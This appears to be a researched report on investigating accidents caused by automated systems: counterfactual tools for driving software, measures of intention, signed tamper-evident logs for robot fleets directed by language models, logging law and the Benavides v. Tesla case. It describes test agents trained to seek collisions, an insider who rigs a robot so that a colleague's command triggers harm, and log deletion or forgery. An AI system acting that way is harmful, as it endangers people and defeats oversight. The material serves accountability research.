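Judson and colleagues tested soid on a crash like the invented one, in the driving simulator Gym-Duckietown. The car under investigation enters an intersection without the right of way and hits a car that signalled right but went straight. The researchers trained three versions of the driver by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties.

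- The standard driver received a large penalty for crashing and a reward for speed. It could enter without the right of way if this seemed safe.
- The impatient driver received rewards essentially for speed alone. Finishing the trip earned 2,000 points, and a collision cost nothing.
- The pathological driver earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing.

The standard, impatient and pathological drivers all made the same move and crashed, so an investigator could not tell from the crash log alone which one was driving. Judson and colleagues proposed two questions to tell them apart. Could a different turn signal have kept the car still? If the car had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited, perhaps to lure the other car into its path? They expected the answers "yes, no" for the standard driver, "no, no" for the impatient one and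 "no, yes" for the pathological one.

The second question in the experiment was broader. It asked whether the car might ever have stayed still if the other car's position could vary over a range and its signal could also vary freely. For the standard driver, the answer had to be yes, because a different signal alone was enough to keep the car still.

| Driver | Might it have stayed still if the signal could vary? | Might it have stayed still if signal and position could vary? |
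|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The three pairs of answers still differ, so the questions distinguish these three drivers. They would not identify a pathological driver among all possible ones, since a harmless program that ignored turn signals but sometimes gave way because of the other car's position could also produce the answers "no, yes". The researchers knew which three candidates they had. A real investigator would need many more questions, and ideally the manufacturer's training records, before accusing anyone of building a car that seeks out crashes.

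The time needed depended mainly on how much the investigator left open.

| What could vary | Paths through the program | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the factual question) | 1 | About 4 s |
| The other car's signal | 3 | About 8 s |
| The signal, with a third car's details added | 3 | About 17 s |
| The signal and the other car's position | 19 | 138 to 280 s |

The third car was outside the intersection and made no difference to the decision. Including it added no paths but doubled the time, because the formulas became longer. Letting the position vary took much longer, mostly because of the symbolic execution. A few minutes would matter little in an investigation that lasts months, but this program was small and only one position varied, over a short range.

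### A tool for lawyers

*soid*, a later paper by Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2024), describes the software in more detail and adds a web page for people who cannot program. The user moves a slider to the critical moment in the log, changes facts about the cars through menus, and asks whether the car "might" or "would" have moved or stopped. The page shows the answer, with an example if there is one. The paper calls the impatient driver "reckless" and adds a "defensive" driver, which does not crash in this scenario.

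Both papers also apply soid to a program that estimates a person's risk of diabetes. The program's decision tree, a learned series of yes-or-no tests, works correctly, but the code around it calculates body mass index as if the inputs were in kilograms and metres, when they are in pounds and inches. For someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall, it would calculate $250 / 70^2 \approx 0.05$ instead of about 36. In the test, this mistake put a high-risk person in the low-risk group.

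soid confirmed the low-risk result in under a second. In about four seconds, it also found that a different weight would have changed the result to high risk. The weight in such an answer can itself be a clue, since the faulty program would calculate an index of 30 for a 70-inch person only at 147,000 pounds. A method that examined only the decision tree would have found nothing wrong. Faults between correct components are common in cyber-physical systems too, so analysing the whole program is a real advantage.

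The 2023 paper sketches how the questions could help divide responsibility between two systems. A truck hides a pedestrian from an automated car. A roadside system mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors recognise the pedestrian too late to avoid a collision. An investigator could ask whether the warning made the car brake, and whether a correct warning would have made it brake harder. If both answers are yes, that would suggest that the roadside system's mistake mattered and that its operator shares responsibility. Two noes would suggest that the warning had little effect on the car's braking, which would shift responsibility towards the car's maker. In a joint model, the proven answers could supply the equation that connects the warning to the braking.

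### Why the purpose of a program matters

The law usually treats deliberate harm more severely than carelessness, and carelessness more severely than an unavoidable accident. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who observed that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked."

Courts cannot replay a human driver's thoughts, so they ask whether the driver's conduct was consistent with a purpose. An investigator can ask the same about a program, though Judson and colleagues do not argue that a program has a mind. The finding is then relevant to the responsibility of the company or person who controls the program, much as an employer answers for how it prepared its staff. Judson and colleagues leave open what should follow if a program behaves as though it were meant to cause harm but the company's documents show that nobody wanted this.

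Many learned programs react to each situation without planning ahead. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that neither psychology nor legal thinking rules out intent in such programs, provided that one considers everything the program has learned to do and the environment in which it learned. This addresses the objection to this approach that programs that do not plan cannot intend anything. The paper adds that identifying intent requires a model of the world, which soid does not use.

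### Measuring evidence of intention

A related method, presented in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023), does use a model of the world. It measures how much a car could have influenced whether a collision happened, and how close its choices came to those of a car trying to cause one. The model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state.

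For any state, a computer can calculate three probabilities of a collision: $P_{\max}$ for a driver who tries as hard as possible to cause one, $P_{\min}$ for a driver who tries as hard as possible to avoid one, and $P$ for the car under investigation. From these come two measures, the scope of agency $\sigma$ and the intention quotient $\rho$:

$$\sigma = P_{\max} - P_{\min}, \qquad \rho = \frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

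Suppose $P_{\max} = 0.9$, $P_{\min} = 0.1$ and $P = 0.7$. Then $\sigma = 0.8$, so the driver had a lot of influence, and $\rho = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75$, so the car's crash probability was much closer to that of the driver seeking a collision than to that of the one avoiding it. On sheet ice, the three values might be 0.90, 0.80 and 0.88. Then $\rho$ is slightly higher, at 0.8, but $\sigma$ is only 0.1. Almost any driver would probably have crashed, so we learn very little from $\rho$.

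For a whole episode, the method averages the scope of agency over all the states. It also averages the quotient, giving more weight to states in which the driver had more influence. If the average scope of agency is at least 0.5, Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In all other cases, they draw no conclusion and examine more scenarios.

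In the researchers' example, a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and the road is slippery. The model has about 120,000 states. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers excluded imaginary drivers who stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because they would avoid most collisions by hardly moving.

The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so the crash alone was inconclusive. The researchers then generated similar scenarios by varying the ice, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there, which helps separate explanations that look alike in the original crash. With the truck gone, a car that had failed to brake only because it could not see the pedestrian should brake, but a car that was trying to hit the pedestrian should not. Across 21 scenarios, including the original, the average quotient and average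 scope of agency both passed their thresholds. The calculation took about five minutes.

The researchers compared this driver, A in the table, with two others that they had given different behavior.

| Driver | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| B | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| C | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

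Driver B is perhaps the most interesting for accountability. It had plenty of influence but used it neither to avoid the pedestrian nor to hit him, which is roughly the result one might expect from a careless driver. The method has no category for carelessness, so it reached its limit of 100 scenarios without an answer, even though manufacturers are much more likely to release a careless car than one designed to hit people.

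The conclusions about A and C also depend on choices that a lawyer could attack. The researchers chose the thresholds and the range of scenarios, and the procedure stops as soon as the averages pass the thresholds. When it stopped, the scope of agency was barely high enough for both drivers. An expert who used this method in a dispute should fix these choices before looking at the results and report how the conclusion changes under other reasonable choices.

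Even a very high quotient does not prove that anyone wanted a collision. If a programming error made a car accelerate whenever it should brake, its quotient could be close to 1, although its makers did not intend this. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to find evidence of intention, partly because they do not know what the agent believes about its surroundings. The quotient can also be too low. *Towards Responsible AI* lists three reasons why an agent may pursue a goal imperfectly: its training stopped too early, it was balancing several goals, or it learned in a world slightly different from the one in the model. A car trained to cause crashes but also to save fuel might therefore get a quotient that understates its intention to crash.

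### What the investigator needs

soid needs the program's code, which a manufacturer may not want to share. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, draws on 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and argues that people cannot effectively challenge a decision with an explanation alone. They also need access to the evidence, so that they can check the result and test alternatives. A soid investigation is a good example, because a company that merely described its software could not give the other side a way to ask its own questions.

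The logs must be accurate, and the code must be the version that was running in the car. Judson and colleagues remark that a formal method is in one sense a better witness than a person, because a program cannot lie. But a company can supply a false log or a different version of the program, and the solver's proofs would then not apply to the actual crash. The next section covers ways to protect records against this.

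soid also assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and internal state always produce the same decision. Real driving software often runs several processes at once, and small differences in timing can affect the result. Symbolic execution of programs that use random numbers is an active research area, but the published tool does not include it.

The two methods differ most in how they treat the surroundings. soid needs no model of traffic, pedestrians or ice. This removes a large source of dispute, but it also means soid can only be used for questions about decisions. The intention method can calculate the probability of a collision, but only if its model includes everything relevant and has the right probabilities. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that such models are often unavailable but hope better simulators will help.

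### The difficulty with large neural networks

Judson and colleagues did not apply soid to deep neural networks, which many automated cars use to interpret camera images and sometimes to steer. In 2023, they called this an important open direction, and the 2024 paper still lists it as future work. No published successor appears to have handled such networks by late 2026. *Towards Responsible AI* extends the explanation of the intention method but still represents the agent as a rule that assigns an action to each state of a Markov decision process. To apply the method to a neural network, investigators would first have to translate the network into such a rule, at least for the situations that matter.

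The number of paths is one obstacle. A common type of unit in a neural network passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, so it acts like an "if" statement. A network with 300 such units could have up to $2^{300}$ paths, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The slowest questions in the soid experiment involved 19 paths.

Specialised programs can often prove properties of a neural network without going through its paths one by one, and Judson and colleagues suggest building them into soid. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams entered such programs, competing on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the following year's competition, held in Lisbon, in *The 7th International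 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But the competition compares tools on networks and properties in standard formats, and an investigator also needs to reason about the code around a network. Another option is to accept weaker guarantees in order to handle larger systems, as VerifAI does. Judson and colleagues consider VerifAI the closest tool to soid.

Even with faster solvers, the question would be hard to state for a network that works directly from camera images. In the soid experiment, the other car's turn signal was a separate input, so the investigator could change it with one menu. A camera image is millions of pixel values, and none of them stands for a turn signal. To ask what the car would have done without the signal, someone has to specify what all those pixels would have looked like, and the other side can dispute the resulting image.

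## Records that a causal finding can rest on

The company under suspicion usually holds the machine's logs, so an investigator who relies on them needs to know who wrote each entry, the order in which entries were written, and whether any are missing.

A mistake about any of these can reverse a finding. Suppose a warehouse robot injures a worker, and the log contains a command to speed up but no command to halt. If the supervisor never sent a halt command, that omission may be a cause of the injury. If someone deleted the command from the log, the supervisor did what was required and the robot failed to halt. Swapping the timestamps of two commands can also change which one appears to have preempted the other.

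### Logs that reveal tampering

A digital signature shows who wrote an entry. The author computes it from the entry and a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if anyone alters even one character. Hashes can be combined in a Merkle tree to protect many entries at once. For four entries, with $H$ as the hash function, the root of the tree is

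$$r = H\bigl(H(H(m_1), H(m_2)),\ H(H(m_3), H(m_4))\bigr).$$

Once the recorder has published $r$, nobody can alter or delete $m_3$ unnoticed, because the changed data would no longer produce $r$. To check $m_1$, an insurer needs only $H(m_2)$ and the combined hash of the last two entries, so the other entries can stay confidential. This assumes that nobody can forge the signatures or break the hash function.

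These tools establish that an entry is authentic, but not that it is true, since a faulty radar can sign a wrong distance. They also cannot protect an entry from being deleted before the recorder publishes the root.

### Commands that cite other commands

In August 2026, Zhixu Du and Yiran Chen of Duke University published *AUDITA*, which combines such a record with causal reasoning. It is meant for fleets of machines that language models direct, along with their human supervisors. Every participant, human or machine, signs its messages. A message is a tuple

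$$m = (a, \pi, C, \varphi, \sigma),$$

where $a$ is the author, $\pi$ the content, $C$ the hashes of the earlier messages that the author is acting on, $\varphi$ the effect that the author undertakes to bring about, and $\sigma$ the signature.

With an ordinary log, an investigator has to infer why a robot moved. Here, a command's author must cite in $C$ the messages that prompted it, and Du and Chen treat each citation as an admission. Recipients sign receipts, which remain as evidence if a message disappears. At regular intervals, the recorder seals the latest batch by publishing its Merkle root. The operator, the vendors and an insurer can also sign the root, so that none of them can rewrite the record alone.

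Audita then sorts the entries. Certified entries pass every check, suspect entries fail at least one, and missing entries are those that a receipt, a seal or another entry refers to but nobody can produce. Only certified entries enter the causal model.

### From the record to a cause

The operator defines the harm as a condition on the recorded state, such as a person being within half a metre of a robot. Audita follows the citations back from the harmful movement to collect the messages that led to it, and adds its variables for omissions.

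Suppose two planning programs each order a robot to speed up, and either order alone is enough to cause an injury. A dispatcher program sends the robot one command that cites both orders, and the robot hits a worker.

The "production gate" checks whether each message had its stated effect and whether an unbroken chain of such effects leads to the harm. Both orders pass, but the second would have failed if the dispatcher had cited only the first planner's order, even though a transcript of the messages could look the same. The gate therefore resolves preemption before any counterfactual calculation.

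Audita tests the remaining messages with the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition. It grades each cause $X$ with Ibrahim and Pretschner's formula for the degree of responsibility, $1/(|X| + |W|)$, where $W$ is again the set of frozen variables. Each participant gets the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. Removing one planner's order would not have prevented the injury, but removing both would have, so each planner gets $1/2$. The dispatcher and the robot's controller each get 1, because the injury required both of them.

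The two programs that passed the order on therefore score higher than the two that issued it. Audita marks the first pair as "conduits" and separately reports whether each participant had a duty and breached it. The full verdict covers duty, breach, causation and harm, the four elements of negligence in tort law. A participant that broke a rule without affecting the outcome is in breach but gets a grade of 0, like Billy with his rock.

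Audita replays the episode without the suspected messages, holding $W$ at its recorded values. It reports the messages as a cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a chosen margin $\delta$. An exact replay requires the same model weights, random seeds and software versions. The replays must also run one at a time, because running several together can change how the computer rounds its arithmetic.

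A company that rents its language model over the internet usually cannot replay it exactly. Audita then runs $n$ replays with the cause and $n$ without it, and reports the cause only if the observed frequency of harm falls by at least

$$\delta + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false report. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $n = 100$, the second term is about 0.30, so Audita would usually miss a cause that raised the risk of injury by 20 percentage points. With 1,000 replays, the term falls to 0.09.

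Nobody can replay the physical part of an accident, so investigators have to simulate the robot, the floor and the worker. A successful replay in the simulator confirms a cause only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

### What someone with a stake in the verdict could do

Du and Chen prove several guarantees, which rest on three assumptions:

- The participants' software can be replayed exactly.
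- Participants influence each other only through the recorded messages.
- Nobody steals a signing key.

Forged entries fail the checks and do not affect the verdict, but deleting entries makes it less precise. If someone deletes the second planner's order, Audita reports the first planner's grade as between $1/2$ and 1, because the remaining evidence no longer rules out that the first planner acted alone. Audita also identifies the author of the missing entry. Destroying evidence cannot fully clear a culprit, because the reported range always includes the original grade.

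An insider with a valid key can do more damage. The insider could program a robot to move dangerously only when a particular colleague's harmless command arrives, and to cite that command. The colleague's command is then a but-for cause of the injury, and no record can prevent this. But Audita finds participants culpable only if their own signed conduct breached a duty, so it would clear the colleague. It can also identify the insider's behavior as the reason the colleague's command led to the injury.

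A participant can follow every rule and still give a wrong answer that leads to harm. Du and Chen prove that where such honest errors are possible, no test that an auditor runs on the record alone can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong answer caused harm.

The verdict also depends heavily on who writes the duties. When the researchers changed the duties but not the causal facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A company that wrote lax duties for its own robots would look innocent, so a court or regulator should check the duties against the law and the contracts.

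### Two experiments

In one experiment, language models worked together on school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator had to combine them according to a declared rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and measured how far each method's grades were from the true ones.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model names the culprit | 0.589 |
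| Remove one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, knowing the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, not knowing them | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so any method that identifies a single culprit was bound to do badly. But the "true" grades already took duties into account, as Audita does and the other methods do not. Without its duties, Audita did no better than removing one message at a time. The experiment therefore shows that duties make a large difference to who is responsible under this definition, but gives less evidence about whether the definition is right. With the weakest of three language models, the Shapley value was more accurate than Audita (an error of 0.041 against 0.111).

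The other experiment used CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents that the researchers based partly on 42 public accident records.

| Situation | Audita | Language model | Remove one message | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two commands, each enough for the harm | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| The same, but one never takes effect | 0 | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| One command preempts another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
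| A supervisor fails to send a halt | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| An error passes down a chain | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

Audita's perfect scores mainly show that the program does what its designers intended, because separate code computed the correct answers from the same definitions. In 300 further accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita named no one as responsible, while the language model always named someone, even though its instructions allowed the answer "NONE". That model was Qwen2.5-72B, which is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

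None of the 42 accident records contained a case like Alice and Bob's, in which either of two commands was sufficient on its own. Du and Chen took that case from the legal and philosophical literature. In the records, accidents that involved several failures would not have happened without all of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the plain but-for test may work for more robot accidents than the standard examples in that literature imply.

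The results of the tampering tests matched the proofs. Forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log framed an innocent participant in all 450 trials, but the same forgeries did not change the signed record's verdict. Deletions widened the reported range, which still contained the true grade in all 450 cases. In 600 simulated insider attacks, the victim always became a genuine cause, but Audita never found the victim culpable.

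The researchers also moved 31% of the coordination off the record, which violated their assumption that messages are recorded. On average, 0.157 of the responsibility then became invisible, but Audita never assigned anyone too much in 1,200 trials. It might do so in other cases. If one of the two planners had contacted the dispatcher privately, the record would show only the other planner's order, whose grade would rise from $1/2$ to 1. Human supervisors talk in corridors and on the phone, so the assumption will often fail for them.

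Each signed message takes only 393 bytes of storage. Computing time is a bigger problem because it roughly doubles with each additional candidate message, from 0.92 seconds for eight messages to 62 seconds for 14. Audita's advantage also disappears when nobody can replay the episode. On 184 ordinary logs from another benchmark, a reduced version of Audita found the responsible agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for a language model reading the same logs. Du and Chen have not yet tested Audita on physical robots.

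### Using a causal model to choose what to log

Recording almost everything a fleet does would be expensive and intrusive. Kacianka shows how a causal model can help a designer decide what to record. In the earlier example of six observations, the drone moved once when the stick did not. If the log also records strong wind during that observation, an analyst can set it aside, and in the other five the drone moves exactly when the stick does. Wind is a confounder here, which means it influences both the suspected cause and the effect.

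The back-door criterion identifies which variables are enough to remove such confusion. A set $Z$ satisfies it for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ if $X$ does not influence anything in $Z$, and $Z$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$ that has an arrow into $X$. There are two ways for a path to be blocked:

- It contains $A \to B \to C$ or $A \leftarrow B \to C$, and $B$ is in $Z$.
- It contains $A \to B \leftarrow C$, and neither $B$ nor anything that $B$ influences is in $Z$.

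Take an invented car that warns its driver earlier if the driver is looking away. Let $A$ stand for an early alert, $E$ for eyes off the road, $P$ for using a phone, $T$ for tiredness and $C$ for a collision. The arrows are

$$P \to E, \quad T \to E, \quad T \to C, \quad E \to A, \quad E \to C, \quad A \to C.$$

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether early alerts prevent collisions. Comparing collision rates with and without them could make the alerts look dangerous, because they sound when drivers are not watching. The paths with an arrow into $A$ are $A \leftarrow E \to C$ and $A \leftarrow E \leftarrow T \to C$. Adjusting for $E$ blocks both, so to answer this question the car needs to record $E$ but not the driver's phone use or tiredness.

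If the regulator instead wants to know how much looking away contributes to collisions, the analyst has to block the path $E \leftarrow T \to C$, so the log has to include tiredness. The analyst should not hold the alert fixed, because it is one of the effects of looking away. In this graph, answering the question about the driver requires more intimate data than answering the question about the machine. This will often be true, because recording everything that directly influences a software decision is enough to block every back-door path, and a designer can usually list a program's inputs but nobody can list everything that influences a person.

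Sometimes nobody can or should record the confounder. In another of Kacianka's examples, wind affects both a pilot's commands and a drone's battery use, but not its engine speed. Each unit of command adds 0.5 units of engine speed, and each unit of engine speed uses 0.5 units of battery. An analyst can estimate these two effects separately and multiply them to get the effect of commands on battery use, $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, without measuring the wind. This approach, called the front-door criterion, could in principle spare a driver from medical monitoring, but only if the driver's health did not directly influence the intermediate step.

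Both criteria concern general causes. In an investigation of a single crash, tiredness becomes relevant again, because an early alert might have saved a rested driver but not an exhausted one. A designer who logs only what the back-door criterion requires may therefore be able to show that a feature is safe on average, but not whether it would have prevented a particular death. The designer can more safely leave out variables with no chain of arrows to the harm, if the model is right.

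### The privacy of drivers and bystanders

A car could protect its driver's privacy by storing only whether the driver's eyes were on the road and discarding the video. But then nobody could check whether the software had judged the driver's gaze correctly. The same problem arises with bystanders, who never agreed to be recorded. In the Tempe crash, a log containing only the label "unknown object" would have protected Elaine Herzberg's privacy but made it harder to establish that the software had misclassified a person.

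Questions of duty can require more private information than questions of cause. Whether Rafaela Vasquez was watching television or reading work messages had no effect on the crash, since she was looking down either way, but it greatly affected how much blame she deserved. Her lawyers disputed which she was doing.

One compromise is to keep detailed data only for the period around a crash. Audita offers another by sealing only the hashes, so an operator can store personal content in encrypted form and later destroy the key. Destroying the key makes the content unreadable but leaves the seal valid. An investigator could no longer replay a decision that depended on that content, though, so the operator would need to consider possible disputes when setting the deletion date.

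### What the law requires as of December 2026

Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car to have an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking from just before, during and after a collision. The law requires protection against manipulation and forbids storing anything that identifies the individual car or its owner. US rules specify what such a recorder must capture but do not require carmakers to install one.

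These recorders have typically covered the last five seconds before impact. Uber's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so a typical recording would miss that detection. The recorders also do not store how software classified an object.

Cars approved under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also need a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency maneuver, and when the driver overrides it. These records help establish whether the driver or the software was in control, but not why the software acted as it did.

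In the United States, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers cars that drive themselves and "Level 2" cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA says the third amended version took effect on June 16, 2025. According to *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, companies must report a crash if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or met another of the order's criteria.

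Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the amended order because the car needing a tow is no longer enough on its own to make a Level 2 crash reportable. NHTSA has since sought to extend and modify the data collection, and Consumer Reports (2026) submitted comments in May.

The EU's AI Act goes further than crash reporting by requiring high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, requires the logs to help people identify risks and monitor the system. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

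The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this logging obligation just before it was due to apply on August 2, 2026, so Du and Chen are wrong to write that it "is in force". It now applies from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components for managing road traffic, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management.

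The same regulation also stopped the Act's logging rules from applying directly to machinery, which matters for Audita because factory robots are its main example. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. The Act's logging rules already did not apply directly to motor vehicles. Even where the Act applies, a type of system already on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

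### The gaps between these duties and the causal methods

| What a causal finding needs | Closest legal duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the driver or the software was in control | UN Regulation No. 157 | Covers only cars approved under that regulation |
| What the software perceived and decided | AI Act logs, from 2027 or 2028 | Does not directly cover cars or machinery, or specify enough data for a replay |
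| Proof that nobody altered or removed entries | Protection of event recorders against manipulation | The AI Act's logging article does not require signatures or published seals |
| What managers and supervisors decided | Crash reports to NHTSA | Reports describe the crash, not staffing or supervision |

A manufacturer could log enough events to satisfy a regulator without recording what an investigator needs to use soid or Audita. The technical standards now in preparation could prevent this by specifying which inputs and version numbers a log must contain.

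The minimum retention period is also short. Prosecutors charged Vasquez two and a half years after the Tempe crash. A company normally preserves its logs once it knows someone has died, but it may already have deleted the records of earlier near misses that would show whether it knew about the problem.

The largest gap is in records about people and organisations. None of these duties would clearly have produced a record of Uber's decision to leave one person alone in the car, or of its supervisors' failure to watch the video. Investigators learned about both from interviews and company documents, which nobody had signed, sealed or linked to what the car did.

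## What courts, regulators and accident investigators could use

A court, a regulator and an accident investigator may all study the same crash for different purposes. A court decides who must pay or be punished. A regulator decides whether a product or practice must change, which depends more on future crashes than on this one. An investigator tries to prevent the next accident and is usually not allowed to assign blame. International rules make prevention the sole purpose of air accident investigations, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in damages suits over the accidents they describe.

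### What a court has to decide

Courts usually treat causation as two questions. The first is cause in fact, meaning whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. The second is legal cause, often called proximate cause in the United States, meaning whether the contribution was close enough to the harm to justify liability. If several parties meet both requirements, many courts divide the fault among them by percentage.

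The but-for test is the normal test for cause in fact, but judges depart from it when it gives absurd results. In a Minnesota case from 1920, a fire started by a railway merged with other fires and burned the plaintiff's property. The railway was liable if its fire was a "substantial" factor, even if the other fires would have done the same damage. A causal model handles this case in the same way as Alice and Bob's collision. In a California case from 1948, two hunters fired at the same time and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from, and a causal model would only return two possible histories with a different culprit in each. The court decided the case by shifting the burden of proof to the hunters, and neither could prove that the pellet was not his.

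In civil cases, the claimant normally has to show that causation is more likely than not. Suppose a faulty feature raises the risk of a crash on some trip from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and never prevents one. If a crash happens, the probability that it would not have happened without the fault is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

If the fault raises the risk of harm from 30% to 50%, the share of the risk due to the fault is $0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4$. This is below one half, so the claimant loses on these figures alone. The share exceeds one half only if the fault more than doubles the risk. The probabilistic definition described earlier requires only that a cause make the harm more likely, so an expert could correctly identify the fault as a cause and the claim could still fail in court.

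Legal cause depends heavily on foreseeability. If an attacker injures a pedestrian and lightning strikes the pedestrian on the way to the ambulance, the injury is a but-for cause of the strike, but few courts would hold the attacker liable for it. A later act by someone else can also break the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have expected it.

| Legal question | What a causal model can supply | What the court still has to decide |
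|---|---|---|
| Cause in fact | Whether the harm would have occurred without the act, and which acts were jointly enough | Whether the equations and recorded facts are right |
| Legal cause | The chain from act to harm, and how likely the harm looked beforehand | Whether the link is close enough for liability |
| Division of fault | How close each factor came to being decisive | How badly each party behaved |

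### Benavides v. Tesla

All three questions came up in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. He pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph, above Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T intersection and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

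The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the evidence before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Tesla's manual warned drivers to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and similar roads, yet the car let its driver, McGee, use it on this one. In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. McGee often got Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into Park and driving on.

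Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause, because no change to Autopilot would have stopped him from reaching for his phone. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have done the same in a car without Autopilot, but argued that Autopilot had made him complacent.

Tesla and the plaintiffs disagree about one equation. Let $M = 1$ if McGee is inclined to take his eyes off the road, $R = 1$ if Tesla lets him use Autopilot there, and $L = 1$ if he looks away and crashes. Tesla's equation is $L = M$, so setting $R$ to 0 doesn't change $L$. The plaintiffs' equation is $L = M \land R$, so without Autopilot he would have kept watching the road. The models of the Tempe crash lacked this equation for human behavior. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, admitted that she had no specific study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped items more often than other drivers.

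Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless let the jury decide. The plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor, but they did not have to rule out the possibility that McGee would have looked away anyway. Bloom also noted that an injury can have several proximate causes. On foreseeability, the plaintiffs could cite the NTSB's 2017 recommendation that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

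The plaintiffs also made an argument that depended less on psychology and that engineers can test. Their expert, Alan Moore, testified that if the car had braked or sounded an alarm when it detected the obstacles, there would have been time to avoid the crash or at least reduce its force. Tesla replied that its emergency brake was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car of that year could have prevented the crash.

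In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% at fault, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026). It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Under the plaintiffs' equation, McGee's inattention and Tesla's design would each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of one half, so neither measure gives the jury's figure of about one third. The jury presumably thought that McGee had behaved worse, and neither formula accounts for how badly each party behaved.

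Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that the verdict punishes the company for leaving out three features that were not standard in 2019: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. It adds that the braking feature could have made cars brake for phantom threats, the same concern that led Uber's engineers to delay hard braking. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

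### Does strict liability make causal analysis unnecessary?

Detailed causal analysis is still useful under strict liability, where a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. Under Florida law, the victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The design claim against Tesla was a strict liability claim, and causation was one of the main disputes.

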